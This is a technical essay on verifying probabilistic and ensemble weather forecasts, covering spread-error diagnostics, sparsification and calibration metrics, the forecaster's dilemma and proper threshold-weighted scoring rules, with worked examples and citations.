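The correlation between spread and absolute error leaves out which side of the mean has the longer tail, because neither quantity depends on direction. Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow's temperature a mean of 30 °C, a standard deviation of 2 °C and a longer tail on the hot side, using a Gumbel distribution (the extreme value distribution with a shape parameter of zero). The chance of passing 36 °C is then 1 in 84. A second forecaster issues the mirror image, with the longer tail on the cold side, which makes the chance less than 1 in 200 billion, and so would never issue a heat warning. If both do this every day, their means, spreads, errors and correlations are identical, so no measure that uses only the mean and the spread can distinguish them.

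### Jewson's offset problem

Jewson's main objection to the correlation is that it doesn't depend on the constant γ in his calibrated standard deviation, γ + δs. Correlation doesn't change when a variable is rescaled or shifted, so the spread s has the same correlation with absolute error before and after this calibration. But the usefulness of the spread does depend on γ. If γ is large compared with the variation in δs, the calibrated uncertainty is nearly the same every day. A forecaster could then ignore the ensemble spread with little loss, but Jewson warns that the correlation may still be high.

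For single days with normal errors, the ceiling on the correlation limits this danger, because a calibrated spread that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with the error. The danger is much greater when an analyst groups the days before calculating the correlation. The table assumes a perfect forecast with log-normal spread, and compares the daily correlation with the correlation between average spread and root-mean-square error in groups of 1,000 days with similar spread. The last column shows b², the improvement in the expected log score over a normal forecast with one fixed spread.

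| b | Correlation, single days | Correlation, groups of 1,000 | Gain per day, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Grouping days averages out the luck in their individual errors, so even a 5% variation in spread produces a high correlation, though it barely improves the forecasts. The same can be true for a forecaster who reaches the highest correlation possible for her forecasts. Jewson therefore recommends checking how much the calibrated spread varies relative to its average, in addition to using his likelihood test.

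### Rank correlation and sparsification

Machine-learning researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each uncertainty and each error with its position in a sorted list. This limits the influence of outliers, but it discards even more information about size. Any transformation that preserves the order of the uncertainties leaves the correlation unchanged.

A related measure comes from computer vision. An analyst removes the cases with the highest stated uncertainty, a few at a time, and tracks the mean absolute error of the rest. If the uncertainty is informative, the error falls. She then repeats the exercise, removing the cases with the largest actual errors, which gives the fastest possible fall. The area between the two curves is the area under the sparsification error curve, or AUSE:

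$$\mathrm{AUSE}=\int_0^1\frac{M_U(\alpha)-M_E(\alpha)}{M(0)}\,d\alpha .$$

M(0) is the mean absolute error of all cases, M_U(α) is the mean absolute error after removing the fraction α of cases with the highest uncertainty, and M_E(α) is the mean absolute error after removing the same fraction with the largest errors. A lower score is better, and a score of zero means that sorting the cases by uncertainty also sorts them by error.

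Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, tested both measures on four artificial datasets. One had constant noise and another varying noise. In the third, each outcome fell at random on one of two curves. In the fourth, the test data covered a gap in the training data. The researchers compared an ensemble of five neural networks with the distribution that generated the data.

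| Data | AUSE, true distribution | AUSE, neural ensemble | Log score, true distribution | Log score, neural ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Varying noise | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two curves | 0.52 | 0.01 | −0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gap in training data | 0.55 | 0.60 | −1.59 | 36.4 |

With constant noise, the true distribution gets an AUSE of 0.59, so, as with the correlation, a value that looks poor may be the best available. In the third row, the neural ensemble missed the two curves and predicted their average, with a spread that matched the distance to either one. Since every outcome lay about that far from the prediction, the spread ranked the errors almost perfectly, and the ensemble got a far better AUSE than the true distribution. A temperature forecast could get a better AUSE in the same way by predicting the average of the outcomes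 with and without a cold front. In the fourth row, the ensemble and the true distribution have similar AUSE values, even though the ensemble's log score is 38 nats worse.

The same researchers tested a network that estimates disparity, the shift of each point between a stereo camera's two images. As they added noise to the images, the network's average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, but its AUSE improved from 0.16 to 0.10.

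They recommend AUSE over Spearman correlation because their rank correlations were near zero almost everywhere and, in their stability test, shrank towards zero as the test set grew. I think those figures are wrong. For the data with varying noise, they report a rank correlation of 0.03 for the true distribution. Their formula for the noise implies a correlation of exactly √0.4, or about 0.63, between the logarithms of spread and absolute error, and a rank correlation of about 0.54. The measured rank correlation should approach 0.54 as the sample grows. The AUSE of 0.23 also shows that the uncertainty was informative. A better reason to distrust Spearman correlation is that it ignores scale, but so does AUSE.

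Papers still report rank correlation in 2026. *FFR* (2026) uses it to compare three methods, which average 0.59, 0.33 and 0.30, and notes that it evaluates ranking, not calibration. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports both Pearson and Spearman correlations along with a binned calibration error.

### Comparing spread and error in bins

A binned comparison restores the scale. The analyst sorts forecasts by stated variance, divides them into B bins, and compares the average variance V in each bin with the mean squared error E. On a plot, a reliable forecast follows the diagonal. One summary of the plot is the expected normalized calibration error, in the version that Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, use:

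$$\mathrm{ENCE}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|V_b-E_b|}{V_b}.$$

Other versions, such as the one in the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), compare square roots, so values from different papers may not be comparable. In the version above, a bin with too much spread contributes less than 1, but a bin with too little spread can contribute any amount.

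Tolloso and colleagues show why ranking and calibration need separate checks. They trained models of molecular energy on the lower-energy half of each molecule's configurations and tested them on higher-energy ones. Ranking, as measured by AUSE, improved because the errors outside the training range were larger and easier to rank. But the calibration error grew about fourfold for one training method and sevenfold for another, and a correction fitted within the training range didn't fix it. The study didn't test weather forecasts, but a forecast of a record flood also extrapolates beyond most of its training data.

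Binned measures have weaknesses too. Even a perfect forecast scores above zero in a finite sample. With 100 normal errors per bin, its expected ENCE is about 0.11, and heavy tails usually raise it. A climatological forecast, with the same correct spread every day, scores as well as the perfect one. The widest spreads, which matter most for extremes, are rare. *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (2023) sensibly adds a histogram of the number of cases to its plots for temperature and precipitation. Small ensembles also flatten the plot, for the reason given in the previous section.

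### Spread-error equality

Forecasting centres more often compare the average variance with the mean squared error over all cases at once. Suppose the n members and the outcome are independent draws from a distribution with variance σ². The outcome varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the ensemble mean varies around it with variance σ²/n. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is the sum,

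$$\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2 .$$

The average ensemble variance, with n − 1 in its denominator, estimates σ². A reliable ensemble should therefore have a mean squared error (n + 1)/n times its average variance. For the five temperatures of 27, 29, 30, 31 and 33 °C, this variance is 5, so the expected squared error is 6 and the typical error 2.4 °C. The spread of 2 °C in the first section looks too small because it used n in the denominator. Roberts and Vitart (2025) point out in *Ensemble Reliability and the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Large-Ensemble Subseasonal Forecasts* that the factor is then (n + 1)/(n − 1). The choice of denominator hardly matters with 50 members, but with five, an analyst who compared that spread directly with the typical error would conclude that a perfect ensemble is 18% too narrow.

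AI weather papers usually report the spread-skill ratio, which is the square root of the corrected variance, divided by the root-mean-square error. A value below 1 suggests too little spread, although *GenCast* (2023) cautions that bias in the mean has the same effect. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports average ratios of 0.92 to 0.97 over the first ten days for its AI ensemble. Most ratios for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble were within a few percent of 1 from day three, but its ratio for temperature one day ahead was 1.97, measured against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. At short range, the ratio depends heavily on which data the analyst treats as the truth.

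Spread-error equality tests whether the stated uncertainty is the right size on average, but not whether it is larger on days when errors tend to be larger. The correlation has the opposite fault, since it ignores size. In the earlier example of the town with settled and unsettled days, suppose a forecaster has the two backwards. She states a standard deviation of 3 °C on settled days, when the true value is 1 °C, and 1 °C on unsettled days, when it is 3 °C. Her average variance and her mean squared error are both 5 °C², so spread-error equality holds exactly, although her log score is 1.8 nats a day worse than it should be.

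Matching spread to error at every place also doesn't guarantee that they match for an average over many places. If the errors at 100 places are independent, each with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the error of their average has a standard deviation of only 0.2 °C. But if each ensemble member is too warm or too cold by the same amount everywhere, the spread of the average is still 2 °C. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) reports this problem in ensembles made by randomly altering the internal weights of AI weather models. Spread at individual grid points stayed calibrated, but ten days ahead the ratio of spread to error for the spatial mean was 3.2 in the GraphCast ensemble. A river flood depends on rain over a whole catchment, so this fault would distort the forecast probability of a flood.

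An ensemble can also have the right amount of spread at each spatial scale but put it in the wrong places. In *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting*, Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues (2026) studied very short-range rainfall forecasts for 20 events in Belgium, made with LDCast, which uses generative AI, and STEPS, a conventional statistical method. For both systems, variance roughly matched squared error at scales above 5 km. The researchers then built substitute ensembles that had the same rainfall intensities and amount of variation at each scale, but placed the variations at random. These substitutes represented the location of the errors almost as well as the originals. LDCast had not been retrained on Belgian data, so a retrained version might do better.

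### The error-spread score

A proper score can test scale and daily variation together. Christensen, Moroz and Palmer (2015), in *Evaluation of ensemble forecast uncertainty using a new proper score*, proposed one that uses only the forecast's mean m, standard deviation σ and skewness γ:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\bigl(\sigma^2-(m-y)^2-(m-y)\,\sigma\gamma\bigr)^2 .$$

The first two terms compare the forecast variance with the squared error, and the third allows for asymmetry. If a forecast has its longer tail on the hot side, outcomes above the mean should have larger squared errors than outcomes below it. The best straight-line prediction of the squared error from the error is σ² + γσ(y − m). The third term lets the score distinguish the two mirror-image forecasters.

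Suppose the truth is normal with standard deviation τ, and the forecast is symmetric with the right mean. The expected score is

$$(\tau^2-\sigma^2)^2+2\tau^4 ,$$

which is smallest at σ = τ. Dividing the spread by ten raises it from 2τ⁴ to 2.98τ⁴, while multiplying by ten raises it to about 9,800τ⁴. The score is therefore very lenient towards overconfidence. Even a forecaster who claims to have no uncertainty at all gets only 3τ⁴.

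Christensen and colleagues used the error-spread score to compare ECMWF's ensemble with a single high-resolution forecast to which they had added the distribution of its past errors. The second forecast is reliable on average, but its uncertainty is the same every day. The error-spread score separated the two, while other scores were comparatively insensitive to the difference. The town example shows the same pattern. A forecaster who issues the pooled error distribution every day scores 98 on average, which is 20% worse than the 82 scored by one who knows which days are settled. The first forecaster's CRPS is only 6% worse. However, the error-spread score is much noisier, so its larger percentage difference is not stronger evidence. By my rough calculation, the difference would exceed two standard errors after about 80 independent days with the error-spread score and about 40 with the CRPS.

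*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) notes that the score is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose one forecast is the true distribution, a normal with mean 30 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the other is a gamma distribution that starts at 26 °C, with mean 29 °C, standard deviation 1.73 °C and skewness 1.15. Putting these numbers into the formula gives both forecasts the same score whatever the temperature turns out to be. But the gamma forecast rules out temperatures below 26 °C, which occur on 2.3% of days.

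The score works poorly for heavy-tailed data because it grows with the fourth power of the error. Its expected value is infinite when the tail parameter ξ is 1/4 or more. Even with lighter tails, an outcome six standard deviations from the mean of a normal forecast adds as much to the total as about 600 ordinary days. I wouldn't use the score for rainfall or river flow without transforming the data first.

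### Unreliable ensembles that pass the usual tests

Operational centres rely heavily on spread-error equality and rank histograms, and Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, show that an unreliable ensemble can pass both. They start from the idea that the truth should be statistically interchangeable with any member. As far as means, variances and correlations are concerned, this requires three conditions:

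- The members have the same long-run mean as the truth.
- The members have the same total variance over the period as the truth.
- Two members correlate with each other as strongly as a member correlates with the truth.

Let Δμ and Δσ² be the members' mean and total variance minus those of the truth, and let ΔC be the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. Dirkson and Buehner prove that the corrected ensemble variance minus the squared error has the expected value

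$$-(\Delta\mu)^2+\Delta\sigma^2-2\,\Delta C .$$

This is zero when all three conditions hold, but also when any combination of faults cancels out. Without bias, equality requires only that Δσ² = 2ΔC.

In one of their simulations, the truth has variance 1 and each ensemble member has variance 4. The covariance is 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. The average ensemble variance is 0.70 and the mean squared error is 0.71, exactly as equality requires for 50 members. The rank histogram is also flat, because the forecasts are too extreme in both directions. The truth falls low in the ensemble on days with warm forecasts and high on days with cold ones, and the low and high ranks balance over all days.

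The ensemble's probabilities for extremes are badly wrong. When the ensemble mean is 2, these covariances imply that the truth averages 1.09 with a standard deviation of only 0.15. The ensemble gives a 66% chance of exceeding 1.64, the level that the truth exceeds 5% of the time overall, but the real chance is about 1 in 10,000. In another simulation, the members vary too little, and the ensemble passes the same tests but predicts extremes too rarely.

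The usual tests can also lead to the wrong correction. In a third case, the members again have variance 4, but both correlations are 0.9. The average ensemble variance is 0.4 and the squared error is 1.0, so an analyst would conclude that the ensemble is too narrow. Adding random noise to each member makes the variance equal the squared error and flattens the histogram, but it makes the forecasts worse. The right correction is to halve every member's departure from the long-run mean, which narrows the ensemble and reduces both the variance and the squared error to 0.1.

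Dirkson and Buehner found the same cancellation in Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. They examined five-day forecasts of temperature in the lower atmosphere (at 925 hPa) for two summer months. Over the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied much more than the real temperatures, but the two terms cancelled. After the researchers removed the average bias, spread matched error and the rank histogram was nearly flat. The ensemble still predicted the warmest 5% of temperatures too often. The problem therefore occurs in practice, but results from one region over two months can't show how common it is.

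They propose reporting three statistics for each place and lead time: the difference in mean, the difference in total variance, and the correlation between members minus the correlation between a member and the truth. The last two are corrected for observation error. The three statistics would have revealed the problem in every case above, and the analyst in the third case would have seen that the members varied too much.

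The estimates need a lot of data. Roberts and Vitart used 80 start dates to adjust 100-member ECMWF forecasts to meet the variance condition and spread-error equality, and the corrections carried random features of the observations into the forecasts.

The three statistics are also averages over all days. The forecaster who confuses settled and unsettled days passes all three because her forecasts have the right mean and total variance, and matching correlations. A binned plot would reveal her mistake, and so would the correlation between her spread and her absolute error, which is −0.51.

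## Why not score forecasts only on the days when an extreme occurred?

If forecasts were scored only on the days when a flood or heatwave occurred, a forecaster who predicted disaster every day would do very well, because her false alarms would not be counted. An analyst who cares about these extremes might choose this approach because scores and diagnostics usually average over all days, most of which are harmless.

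Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. The public pays attention to forecasts mainly after a catastrophe, which is when an honest forecaster looks bad. For example, after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists were acquitted only in 2015.

### Three forecasters

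Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the dilemma with a simulation. For each of 10,000 cases, they draw μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then draw the outcome Y from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. Y could be a day's temperature, measured in standard deviations from its long-run average. The predictable part of Y is μ, which accounts for one third of the variance.

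The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The extremist also knows μ but adds 2.5 to it, so on an average day she gives an 80% chance to an outcome that occurs 5% of the time.

| Forecaster | Log score, all cases | Log score, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes |
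|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist comes last by a wide margin over all cases, but first on both scores over the top 5% of outcomes. Her log score averages about 6.1 on the other 95%, compared with 1.2 for the perfect forecaster.

The perfect forecaster does badly on extremes because an extreme outcome usually needs luck as well as a high μ. The top 5% of outcomes average 2.06, but μ averages only 0.69 on those days, and the remaining 1.38 is unpredictable luck. The perfect forecast is therefore 1.38 too low on average, slightly further off than the extremist's, which is 1.12 too high.

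### Why the restricted score is improper

Keeping only extreme days amounts to multiplying each day's score by a weight w(y) that is 1 if the outcome passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. (The analyst then divides by the number of extreme days, but that number is the same for every forecaster and doesn't affect the ranking.) Suppose the true density is g and the forecaster issues f. Write c for the average weight, ∫wg dy, and h for the density wg/c. The expected weighted log score is

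$$-\int w\,g\log f\,dy \;=\; c\left[-\int h\log h\,dy+\int h\log\frac{h}{f}\,dy\right].$$

The forecaster controls only the last integral, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f from h. It is zero only when f = h, so her best report is h, which is proportional to the weight times the true density g. Unless the weight is constant, h differs from g and the rule is improper.

The same argument works for any proper score S, since the expected value of w(Y)S(f, Y) under g is c times the expected value of S(f, Y) under h. Lerch and colleagues credit this general result to Gneiting and Ranjan, and it also appears in *Ensemble Verification II*, part of ECMWF's training material.

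Suppose the forecast from the first section, a normal distribution with mean 30 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, is exactly right. The temperature then has a 2.3% chance of passing 34 °C. If only days above 34 °C are scored, the forecaster does best by reporting only the part of her distribution above 34 °C, scaled up to a total probability of 1. She would then forecast with certainty that the temperature will pass 34 °C, with an average of 34.7 °C. Her log score would improve by 3.8 nats on every scored day, and the infinite penalties on the other 97.7% of days would be left out.

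A less blatant exaggeration can also beat the correct forecast. A normal forecast with the same mean and a standard deviation of 4 °C has a higher density than the correct one at every temperature above 32.7 °C, so it scores better on every day counted if an analyst scores only days above 33 °C. Lerch (2012) notes in *Verification of probabilistic forecasts for rare and extreme events* that a forecast with a fatter tail can win this way whatever the true distribution is.

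Training a model on such a score also leads it to overpredict extremes. In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models* (2025), Wessel, Ferro and colleagues fitted two versions of a model to two-day wind forecasts for 124 British weather stations, one with the ordinary CRPS and the other with the CRPS multiplied by a weight that rose with the observed wind speed. On test days with winds above the 90th percentile, the weighted version's CRPS was 26% better. But over all test days, its Brier score for exceeding that level was 18% worse, because it predicted strong winds far too often. Wessel and colleagues note that adding extra copies of extreme days to the training data has a similar effect.

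Single-value forecasts have the same problem. On days above a threshold, a forecaster gets the lowest squared error, on average, by always forecasting the mean of the outcomes above that threshold, which is 34.7 °C in the example. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based model with three AI models on record-breaking weather in 2022. The physics-based model generally had the lowest squared error on observed records. It also forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, and 65% of the heat records it forecast didn't happen. Squared error on observed records leaves out those false alarms, and the model no longer led consistently on scores that include them. According to *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), some recent evaluations of extremes are still affected by the dilemma.

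### Selecting days by the forecast instead

An analyst can legitimately concentrate on dangerous days by choosing them before the outcome is known. Let X stand for everything the forecaster knows when she issues her forecast F, and let the weight v(X) depend only on that. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[v(X)\,S(F,Y)\mid X]=v(X)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,Y)\mid X].$$

The weight is already fixed when the forecaster chooses her report, so it can't change which report is best. If S is proper, reporting what she believes still gives her the best expected score on every selected day.

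Lerch tested both kinds of selection on two-day forecasts of wind gusts at 83 stations in the Pacific Northwest in 2008. One forecast was a regression that turned an eight-member ensemble into a calibrated normal distribution. Another resembled a forecaster who always predicts extremes. It issued the same extreme value distribution at every station every day, fitted only to past gusts of at least 29 knots, roughly the top tenth. The climatological forecast used past gusts of all strengths.

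| Gusts scored | CRPS, regression | CRPS, fixed high-wind forecast | CRPS, climatological |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.56 | 10.35 | 3.08 |
| Observed gust at least 29 knots | 6.44 | 2.34 | 10.10 |
| Median ensemble forecast at least 29 knots | 3.88 | 5.57 | 6.11 |

Among days with observed extremes, the forecast that never changed had the best CRPS of all the methods Lerch tried, though it contained no information about any particular day. When days were selected by the ensemble forecast instead, the regression ranked first again. The regression's errors were larger than usual on those days because of the windy weather, not because of how the days were selected.

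The selection rule must not use the outcome at all. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) warns that the dilemma also arises if analysts keep the days on which an extreme was "either observed, or forecast or perhaps both". Including the forecast extremes brings in some of the false alarms, but the outcome still helps to decide which days count.

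Using one competitor's forecasts to select the days causes other problems. If forecaster A knows that only her high forecasts count, she can avoid being scored on a difficult day by forecasting just below the threshold. The rule can also be unfair to a rival. Suppose the outcome is a + b plus noise, where a and b are independent standard normal variables, A knows only a, and B knows only b. On the days when a is in its top 5%, A's forecasts and the outcomes both average 2.06, but B's forecasts average zero. B looks biased, although her forecasts are calibrated given what she knows. It is safer to select days using information that both forecasters have and neither controls, such as an ensemble that both use as input.

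### When the effect is strong

In the simulation, the unpredictable share of the variance, σ², was 2/3. Lerch and colleagues also varied σ² while keeping the total variance at 1. When σ² was small, the perfect forecaster scored better than the extremist even on the extreme days. The researchers conclude that the dilemma arises in systems with moderate to low predictability.

The log score shows how this works. Let m be the average of the top 5% of outcomes, 2.06. On those days the perfect forecast is too low by σ²m on average. A forecaster who adds a constant δ to the perfect mean therefore gains an expected lead, on the extreme days, of

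$$\delta m-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The extremist's δ is 2.5, so she leads only if σ² is above 0.61. The lead is largest when δ = σ²m, where it equals σ²m²/2.

| Unpredictable share σ² | Lead of the extremist, nats | Most profitable δ | Lead with that δ, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −57 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | −10 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.86 | 1.91 |

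The extremist's large bias leads to a very poor restricted score when the weather is predictable, but a small enough exaggeration improves the score at any level of predictability. The incentive to exaggerate is weak for tomorrow's temperature, which can be forecast with little uncertainty, and strong for heavy rain ten days ahead. Restricted scores are therefore least trustworthy at the lead times where forecasters most need to know whether early warnings are any good.

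### Spread and error on extreme days

Restricting a diagnostic to observed extremes distorts it too. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster's spread is always 0.82, which is correct. On the days with the highest 5% of outcomes, her root-mean-square error is 1.47, so her spread appears to be little more than half what it should be. If the analyst first subtracts the average bias of 1.38, the standard deviation of the remaining errors is only 0.53, and the same spread appears much too wide. But if the analyst selects the days with the highest 5% of forecast means, the errors average zero and their standard deviation is 0.82, which matches her spread.

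Checking prediction intervals only on extreme outcomes misleads in the same way. In a similar simulation, Lerch kept only the top 1% of outcomes. The ideal forecaster's 80% intervals contained the outcome 18% of the time, while those of a forecaster with a constant bias of 2.5 contained it 82% of the time.

Keeping only the extreme days can nearly eliminate the correlation between spread and error. In the town described earlier, the true standard deviation is 1 °C on settled days and 3 °C on unsettled ones, and a perfect forecaster's correlation is 0.51. If the forecast mean is always 30 °C and an analyst keeps only days above 34 °C, about one unsettled day in 11 qualifies, but only one settled day in 32,000. Nearly all the remaining days have the same spread, so the correlation falls to 0.02. The forecaster's spread identified the days at risk of extreme heat almost perfectly, but the selection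 removed the settled days needed to show this.

In *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables*, Bellier, Zin and Bontron (2017) examine the effects of stratification, which means dividing forecasts into groups. Grouping by the observation makes the rank histogram clearly uneven even for a calibrated ensemble, so they recommend grouping by the forecast. They illustrate their approach with two sets of area-average rainfall forecasts.

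Bellier and colleagues add that grouping by the forecast can still create statistical artefacts, and they propose a graphical test to detect them. One source is sampling error in a small ensemble. Suppose that every day the outcome and five ensemble members are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The days with the highest 5% of ensemble means are those on which the members happened to be warm. On those days the ensemble mean is 1.8 °C too high on average, so a perfect ensemble appears to have a warm bias. With 50 members the apparent bias is 0.6 °C. It is smaller still when the weather varies predictably from day to day, because a high ensemble mean then mostly reflects predictable warmth rather than chance.

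### What a review after a disaster can establish

A review of one flood or heatwave examines a case chosen because the extreme occurred, so it can't show whether a forecast probability of 5% was too low. It can settle many factual questions, such as whether the gauges worked, when forecasters issued a warning, whether the warning reached the people at risk, and whether they acted on it. These would have been the more useful questions in the Pacific Northwest in 2021, where forecasts predicted the heat well several days ahead.

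One news headline collected by Lerch and colleagues blamed bad data for the failure to predict a flood in Nashville, and another reported that the US National Weather Service had changed its criteria for hurricane warnings after criticism over Hurricane Sandy. Investigators can trace a data fault or a badly designed warning rule from the records of a single event, and can also check whether a forecast had ruled the event out completely.

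A disaster provides some evidence about which of two forecasts was better, as long as reviewers also count the other days. Suppose service A gave a 20% chance of a flood, service B gave 1%, and the river flooded. The flood was 20 times as likely under A's forecast, which gives A a lead of 3.0 nats. But each day without a flood on which the services issue the same two forecasts reduces that lead by 0.21 nats, so 15 such days would more than cancel it. To judge whether A's warning showed skill, reviewers therefore need to find every earlier day on which A gave a similar probability and count the floods that followed.

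## Which scoring rules emphasise extremes and stay proper?

Scoring only the days with an extreme outcome is improper because it leaves out false alarms. A proper alternative scores every day but ignores how each forecast spread its probability below a chosen threshold. This still penalises a forecaster for giving extreme heat too much probability on a day that turns out mild, but not for being a degree out on an ordinary afternoon.

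### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for passing every possible threshold z. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Lerch and colleagues recommend among others, multiplies each of those Brier scores by a weight:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

The weight w(z) is never negative and depends on the threshold z, not on the outcome y. This keeps the score proper, because multiplying each Brier score by a fixed number doesn't change which forecast has the best expected score.

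The simplest weight is 1 from some threshold t upwards and 0 below it, so the integral starts at t. *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) proves that the result equals the ordinary CRPS after censoring, which means raising every forecast or observed value below t to t. After censoring, neither the forecast probability nor the observation lies below t, so the gap between the two curves is zero there. Censoring leaves both curves unchanged from t upwards.

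This makes the score easy to compute for an ensemble. For example, if the members are 27, 29, 30, 31 and 33 °C and the threshold is 30 °C, the censored members are 30, 30, 30, 31 and 33 °C. Half their average distance from one another is 0.56 °C.

| Outcome | Censored outcome | Average distance to members | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Ordinary CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 °C | 30 °C | 0.80 | 0.24 °C | 1.28 °C |
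| 31 °C | 31 °C | 1.00 | 0.44 °C | 0.68 °C |
| 36 °C | 36 °C | 5.20 | 4.64 °C | 4.88 °C |

An outcome of 20 °C would also score 0.24 °C, which is the penalty for the two members above 30 °C. With a threshold of 34 °C, all five members move up to 34 °C. The ensemble then scores zero on every day that stays below 34 °C, and 2 °C if the temperature reaches 36 °C.

### The conditional and censored likelihood scores

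Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) adapted the log score in two ways. Their conditional likelihood score is zero when the outcome is at or below t. When the outcome is above t, it is the log score of the forecast's conditional distribution, meaning the part above t scaled up to a total probability of 1:

$$\mathrm{CL}(F,y)=-\mathbf 1\{y>t\}\,\log\frac{f(y)}{1-F(t)} .$$

The scaling removes any information about the forecaster's probability that the outcome would exceed t. If she multiplies her density above t by 20, then 1 − F(t) is also 20 times as large, and the ratio stays the same.

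The censored likelihood score keeps that information:

$$\mathrm{CSL}(F,y)=-\mathbf 1\{y>t\}\,\log f(y)-\mathbf 1\{y\le t\}\,\log F(t) .$$

As Ólafsdóttir and colleagues explain, it is the conditional score plus the log score for whether the outcome exceeds t. Suppose the temperature truly follows a normal distribution with mean 30 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and t is 34 °C. The table compares three forecasts. The first is the true distribution, the second has the same shape above 34 °C but gives temperatures in that range 20 times the probability, and the third gives them zero probability.

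| Chance of passing 34 °C | twCRPS, mild day | twCRPS at 36 °C | Conditional score at 36 °C | Censored score, mild day | Censored score at 36 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (true) | 0.0002 °C | 1.97 °C | 2.33 | 0.02 | 6.11 |
| 45.5% | 0.08 °C | 1.43 °C | 2.33 | 0.61 | 3.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 °C | undefined | 0 | infinite |

The conditional score can't distinguish between the first two forecasts, but the other two scores can because they penalise the exaggerated forecast on every mild day. The exaggerated forecast's average threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.090 °C, compared with 0.0168 °C for the true distribution.

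The third forecast has an average score of 0.0170 °C, only about 1% worse than the true distribution. The threshold-weighted CRPS therefore barely penalises a forecaster who always gives extreme heat zero probability, whereas the censored likelihood score gives her an infinite penalty the first time extreme heat occurs. The ordinary CRPS has the same weakness, but the weakness matters more in a score meant to judge forecasts of extremes.

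The censored likelihood score needs a density, which an ensemble doesn't provide, and it jumps at the threshold. For the true forecast in the table, the score is 0.02 if the temperature stops just short of 34 °C and 3.61 if it goes just above, so a small thermometer error can change the score greatly. The threshold-weighted CRPS changes smoothly across the threshold.

### Conditioning or censoring

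Both methods extend to other scores. Holzmann and Klar (2017) showed that conditioning turns any proper score into a proper score for a chosen region, according to *Weighted scoring rules* in the documentation of the scoringrules software package. This follows from the previous section, because when an analyst scores only the extreme days, the forecaster does best by reporting the true distribution restricted to extremes. If the analyst restricts every forecast in this way herself, an honest forecast becomes the best one.

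The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, since it ignores the probability of entering the region. Holzmann and Klar solve this by adding a proper score for the yes-or-no event. According to the scoringrules documentation, the two parts may be on incompatible scales, so one dominates the total. Using log scores for both parts avoids this problem, and their sum is the censored likelihood score.

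The sum of a Brier score and a conditional CRPS is proper only if the Brier score, which covers the yes-or-no forecast of exceeding the threshold, counts on every day. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) print a formula that includes the Brier score only when the outcome is at or below the threshold, in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*. That formula is improper because a forecaster could keep the right shape above the threshold but shrink the probability of exceeding it almost to zero, and avoid nearly all of the Brier penalty.

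Conditioning also fails when a forecast gives the region zero probability, because there is no probability to rescale. This is common with ensemble forecasts of rare events. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, recommends conditional scores only when the event is not rare or the weight is positive everywhere.

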